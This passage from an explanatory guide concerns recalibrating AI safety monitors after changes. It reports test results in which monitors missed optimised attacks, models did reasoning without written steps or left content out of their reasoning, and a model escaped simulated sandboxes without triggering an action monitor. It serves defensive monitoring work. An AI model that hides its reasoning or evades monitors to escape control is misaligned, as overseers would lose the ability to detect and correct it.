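The choice of attacks can affect the test result more than the choice of rule. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which one monitor missed 0.2% to 0.5% of simply prompted attacks but up to 23% of optimised ones.

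### Rechecking after a change

A threshold is valid only for the traffic and monitors that the operator measured. The daily number of alarms is the easiest measure to watch. If it is normally about 200 and the alarms come from independent sessions, it will rarely exceed 240 by chance. In practice, alarms come in clusters, so counts from past weeks give a better idea of the normal range.

A broken monitor may not change that number much, because the other monitors keep working. Pramod and colleagues found such a failure when they ran Qwen3.6 with its default settings. The model used up its output allowance on reasoning before it gave a score, and the software recorded the lowest score instead. One monitor's AUC on decomposition attacks dropped from 0.967 to 0.500. The number of different scores it produced also fell from 303 to 10, a warning sign operators can check for without labelled cases.

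A monitor can also become less useful because the agents it watches have changed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests advanced models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) concludes that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

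Visible reasoning is one of these properties. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied the same two abilities at OpenAI and expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale.

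This is a good reason to re-estimate the weight of any monitor that reads reasoning. For example, attacks might raise a reasoning monitor's score by 3 standard deviations and an action monitor's by 2, with independent errors. The best weights are then 3 and 2, and the weighted sum catches 90% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. If a new agent model writes less revealing reasoning, the rise in the reasoning monitor's score may shrink to 1 standard deviation.

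| Rule after the change | Recall |
|---|---|
| Old weights, 3 and 2 | 35% |
| Action monitor alone | 37% |
| New weights, 1 and 2 | 46% |

With the old weights, the combination is slightly worse than the action monitor alone. New weights recover some of the loss, but most of it is permanent because the evidence is no longer in the text.

Putting all the weight on actions is also risky. AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (restricted computing environments) while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and AISI tested a pre-release version without its safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

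The operator could not detect any of this from the daily number of alarms, because scores on harmless sessions can stay the same while scores on attacks fall. Nor could the operator detect it with old planted attacks, since they contain the old model's reasoning. Whenever the agent model changes, the operator needs to generate new attacks with the new model and rerun the tests.
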